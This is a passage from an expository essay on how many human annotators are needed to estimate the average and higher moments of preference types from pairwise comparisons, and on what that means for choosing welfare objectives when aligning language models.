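Even when all these conditions hold, a developer hears from only a limited number of people. Ge and colleagues calculate how many annotators are enough to estimate a moment to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For the first moment, this means the estimated average utility of any response with an embedding of length 1 is off by at most ε. For the kth moment, the same holds for the average of utility raised to the power k.

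### The average type

With one comparison per annotator, a sufficient number of annotators for the average type is of order

(d/ε²) · log(1/δ).

The number of annotators needed grows with d because each answer gives little information. The earlier estimate divides each question direction q by c_d, which is about 0.4/√d, so each answer adds a vector of length about 2.5√d to the average, while the type being estimated has length 1. Averaging over N people shrinks the random part by a factor of √N, so N must grow in proportion to d/ε² to keep the error near ε.

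In ten dimensions, reaching a typical error of 0.1 takes about 3,000 annotators. Half as many are enough if the developer also uses the answers that favour the second response, which Ge and colleagues' formula counts as zero. The developer would add q when an annotator picks the first response, subtract q when they pick the second, and divide the average by 2c_d. In 1,000 dimensions, this method needs about 157,000 annotators for the same error.

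No method can improve on the order d/ε². In *Unified lower bounds for interactive high-dimensional estimation under information constraints*, Acharya, Canonne and colleagues (2020) study how well anyone can estimate an average when each person sends only a few bits (a comparison label is one bit), even if each message may depend on all the earlier ones. For vectors of length 1, their results imply that the total number of bits must be at least of order d/ε², so asking each person more questions does not avoid the limit.

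The dimension matters much less if the developer only wants to score a few responses chosen in advance. For one response with an embedding φ of length 1, each answer adds or subtracts (q · φ)/(2c_d), which has a typical size of about 1.25 in any high dimension. About 150 annotators then give a standard error of 0.1, whether the embedding has ten coordinates or 1,000. For a longer list, the number of annotators needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. These smaller numbers are not enough if the developer trains a model against the estimates, because training searches through very many responses and tends to find those with scores that are too high.

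All these figures assume that annotators answer consistently. If they instead follow the Bradley–Terry rule, with ten coordinates and q of length 1, the constant falls from 0.129 to 0.0245, and the same accuracy takes about 28 times as many annotators. Using pairs of responses that differ more would reduce this increase.

### Higher moments

With k linked answers per person, the developer multiplies the coordinates of the k question directions, as in the earlier method for the second moment. Ge and colleagues prove that a sufficient number of annotators is of order

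((2π)^k · k · d^⌈k/2⌉ / ε²) · log(d/δ),

where ⌈k/2⌉ is k/2 rounded up. If they had treated the products as one long list of d^k numbers, the bound would have grown like d^k. They instead arrange the numbers in a table that is as close to square as possible and apply a theorem about random matrices, which removes about half of the exponent. For the second moment, the bound grows only in proportion to d, apart from the logarithm, just as for the average type.

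Two linked answers are enough for every moment, but the bound is then much larger:

(k(d + 1)^(3k+2) / ε²) · log(d/δ).

For example, the developer can estimate an average product of four coordinates by splitting it into a product of three and a single coordinate. Single comparisons reveal averages of products of an odd number of coordinates, so one of an annotator's two answers can stand for the product of three and the other for the remaining coordinate. The developer can multiply the two answers because the same person gave both.

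The table gives both bounds for ten coordinates, without constants and logarithms. Each number still has to be divided by ε².

| Moment | k linked answers per person | Two linked answers per person |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 790 | 4.3 × 10⁸ |
| Third | 74,000 | 8.6 × 10¹¹ |
| Fourth | 6 × 10⁵ | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ |

These numbers are upper bounds, so fewer people may be enough. The first row shows that the last column is far too high. For the second moment, both theorems describe the same data, two linked answers per person, but the bound in the last column is more than 500,000 times the other. To prove the larger bound, Ge and colleagues limit each entry of the moment by its largest possible value and then add up these limits.

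We can also do far better for the fourth moment by writing out the weights. Let t = q · φ for the first question and t′ = q′ · φ for the second, and let z and z′ be 1 if the annotator picks the first response and −1 otherwise. If an annotator's utility for φ is u, then

[z(3t − (d + 1)t³) / (2c_d)] × [z′t′ / (2c_d)]

averages exactly u⁴ over random questions, because the first bracket averages u³ and the second averages u. In ten dimensions, about 7.4/ε² annotators give a standard error of ε for one response chosen in advance. Four linked answers per person would reduce this only to 5.0/ε². To cover all responses at once with two answers each, about 20,000/ε² annotators are enough for a typical error of ε. Most of the huge gap in the table's last row thus comes from the proof and not from a lack of information in the answers.

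Recovering the whole type distribution is much harder than recovering a few moments. Gautier and Le Pennec (2011), in *Adaptive estimation in the nonparametric random coefficients binary choice model*, study single answers from a population in which no type occurs together with its opposite, so that these answers identify the distribution. They prove that the worst-case error of any method shrinks no faster than about

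n^(−s/(2s + 2d − 1)),

where n is the number of people and s measures how smooth the distribution is. Their own method comes close to this limit. With d = 10 and s = 2, halving the error takes about 2,900 times as many people, compared with four times as many for a fixed moment. In their simulations with only three coordinates and a single cluster of types, the total error was still 0.32 with 10,000 people, on a scale where 2 means that the estimated and true distributions do not overlap at all.

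### What each objective needs

To find the response with the highest average utility, a developer only needs to estimate the average type. If that estimate is within ε of the truth and no embedding is longer than B, the estimated average utility of every response is within εB of its true value. The response with the highest estimate then has an average utility within 2εB of the best, since the developer might overrate it by εB and underrate the best response by as much.

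Risk-adjusted welfare, the average minus α standard deviations, also requires the second moment. Ge and colleagues use two linked answers per person and guarantee an error of at most

√3 · (α + 1) · B · √ε.

The √ε comes from taking the square root of the variance to get the standard deviation. If everyone agrees about a response but the estimated variance is 0.01 instead of zero, the estimated standard deviation is 0.1. Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes 16 times as many annotators, instead of four times as many. With α = 1 and B = 1, guaranteeing an error of 0.1 requires ε to be about 0.0008, which takes roughly 14,000 times as many annotators as guaranteeing the same error for average utility.

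This worst case arises for responses on which people nearly agree. If the true standard deviation is 0.6, as for the purely warm response in the population of Anas and Bens, the error in the estimated standard deviation is at most 5ε. A developer could avoid the problem by penalising the variance instead of the standard deviation, because the error in the estimated variance is always proportional to ε.

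For Nash welfare, the average logarithm of utility, Ge and colleagues replace the logarithm by a polynomial of degree k. The polynomial's average depends only on the first k moments. If everyone's utility for a response lies between a and b, the error is at most

((√r − 1) / (k + 1)) · (1 − 2/(√r + 1))^k, with r = b/a.

The theorem as printed defines r as a/b, but this must be a slip, because the proof works with b/a, and a/b would make the bound negative for every even k.

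| Highest utility divided by lowest | Moments that guarantee an error of at most 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2 |
| 25 | 7 |
| 100 | 13 |
| 10,000 | 135 |

Ge and colleagues write in their discussion that the first two moments support Nash welfare, but their theorem justifies this only when utilities are fairly close together. In the earlier example with utilities of 1, 2 and 3, two moments give an error of at most 0.018, which is small enough to tell Nash scores of 0.69 and 0.55 apart. When the highest utility is 100 times the lowest, the error bound for two moments is 2.0, too large for most decisions.

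The theorem also assumes that the developer knows the moments exactly. The polynomial multiplies any error in a moment by that moment's coefficient. For the degree-13 polynomial in the table, with the highest utility set to 1, some coefficients exceed a million. A developer who uses estimated moments would therefore need them to be extremely accurate. Ge and colleagues give no sample size for Nash welfare as a whole.

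Nash welfare requires every annotator's utility to be positive. In the linear model, if θ · φ is positive for every type θ, all the types lie in one half of the sphere, and single comparisons already identify the whole type distribution. Ge and colleagues' statement that single comparisons generally cannot support Nash welfare is therefore right only if the developer makes utilities positive some other way, such as by adding a constant. Linked answers are still useful in the half-sphere case because they give the second moment directly, without an estimate of the whole distribution.

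A developer might also offer users several responses and let each user pick a favourite. Ge and colleagues score a set of responses by the average utility that annotators get from their favourite in it. They prove that about 2Bd/ε moments, where B bounds utility, are enough to find a set within ε of the best. This formula omits a constant from their proof. With d = 10, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, it gives 200 moments. Their bound for linked answers would then require more than 10²⁶⁰ annotators, each answering 200 questions. They do not claim that so many moments are necessary.

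For a particular set, the developer can avoid moments by asking each person to pick their favourite in the set and then answer a comparison in a random direction q. If φ is the favourite's embedding, then z(q · φ)/(2c_d) averages to exactly the utility this person gets from the favourite, because zq/(2c_d) averages to the person's type. In ten dimensions, with embeddings of length 1, about 150 annotators give a standard error of 0.1. If each annotator instead ranks ten responses before the random comparison, the same data can score all 45 possible pairs. Like the theorem, this method relies on linear utility and types of length 1.

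### More people or more answers from each person

Suppose a developer can collect a fixed number of answers and must decide how many people to ask. The table gives the total number of answers needed for a standard error of 0.01 for one response chosen in advance. It assumes ten coordinates, types spread evenly over all directions and consistent annotators. For the squared utility, the calculation uses every pair of answers from the same person.

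| Answers per person | Total answers for average utility | Total answers for average squared utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,900 | not identified |
| 2 | 15,900 | 44,500 |
| 5 | 18,900 | 15,500 |
| 10 | 23,900 | 10,800 |
| 50 | 63,900 | 13,300 |

To estimate average utility, it is best to ask as many different people as possible, but a second answer from the same person is almost as useful as an answer from someone new. Collecting two answers per person instead of one takes only 7% more answers in total to reach the same precision. The increase is larger for responses that people disagree about more. It is 24% for the purely warm response, whose utility has a variance of 0.36 across people.

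Estimating the second moment requires at least two answers per annotator, but asking each person for more reduces the total number needed. Ten answers from one person contain 45 pairs, so with ten answers each, the developer needs only about a quarter as many in total as with two each. The optimum in this example is about 17 each. Beyond that, the developer learns more about each person but samples too few people.

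Collecting more answers per person is even more useful when annotators are inconsistent. With two answers each, the noise in one answer multiplies the noise in the other, so the factor of 28 for the average type becomes almost 800 for the second moment. More pairs from each person recover much of this loss, but fatigue and changing preferences limit how many answers each person can usefully give, which the table doesn't account for.

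The same reasoning applies to risk-adjusted welfare, and to Nash welfare when two moments approximate it well. For a set of responses, the developer needs at least one answer that shows the person's favourite and another that helps measure its utility. A developer who hasn't chosen an objective could reasonably ask everyone two questions, since this loses little accuracy for the average and still lets them choose another objective later.

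### When the average is enough

Average utility is easiest to defend when people use the model many times and their gains and losses even out. Suppose a model is warm on half of its prompts and equally cold on the other half. Each response favours either Ana or Ben, but over a week they are equally well off. Penalising the spread for each response would count an inequality that disappears in the total. A developer can instead apply the penalty to the average embedding of all the responses a person receives, which requires no further moments.

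The argument for weighing inequality is strongest when the same people lose every time. Suppose a change in tone raises utility by 0.2 for 90% of users and lowers it by 1 for the rest. Average utility rises by 0.08, so a utilitarian would make the change. The standard deviation of these gains and losses is 0.36, so a developer who maximises risk-adjusted welfare would reject the change for any α above 0.22. Without the second moment, the developer could not distinguish this change from one that raises every user's utility by 0.08.

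However, risk-adjusted welfare can also be lower for a response that helps some people and hurts nobody. Suppose one response gives everyone a utility of zero, while another gives 10% of people a utility of 1 and the rest zero. The second has an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so with α = 1 its score is −0.2, below the first response's score of zero. Nash welfare avoids this problem because the logarithm rises whenever someone's utility does. This is a good reason to prefer it when utilities have a meaningful zero point and do not vary too widely.

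Objectives that penalise disagreement may also favour bland responses. Under ideal conditions, the standard reward model follows Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a classic criticism of these scores, which is that they can favour an option everyone finds acceptable over a distinctive one that some people love and others dislike. A penalty on the standard deviation adds to this tendency. For creative writing, or for questions on which people hold different values, a developer may do better to offer several responses than to search for one that avoids disagreement.
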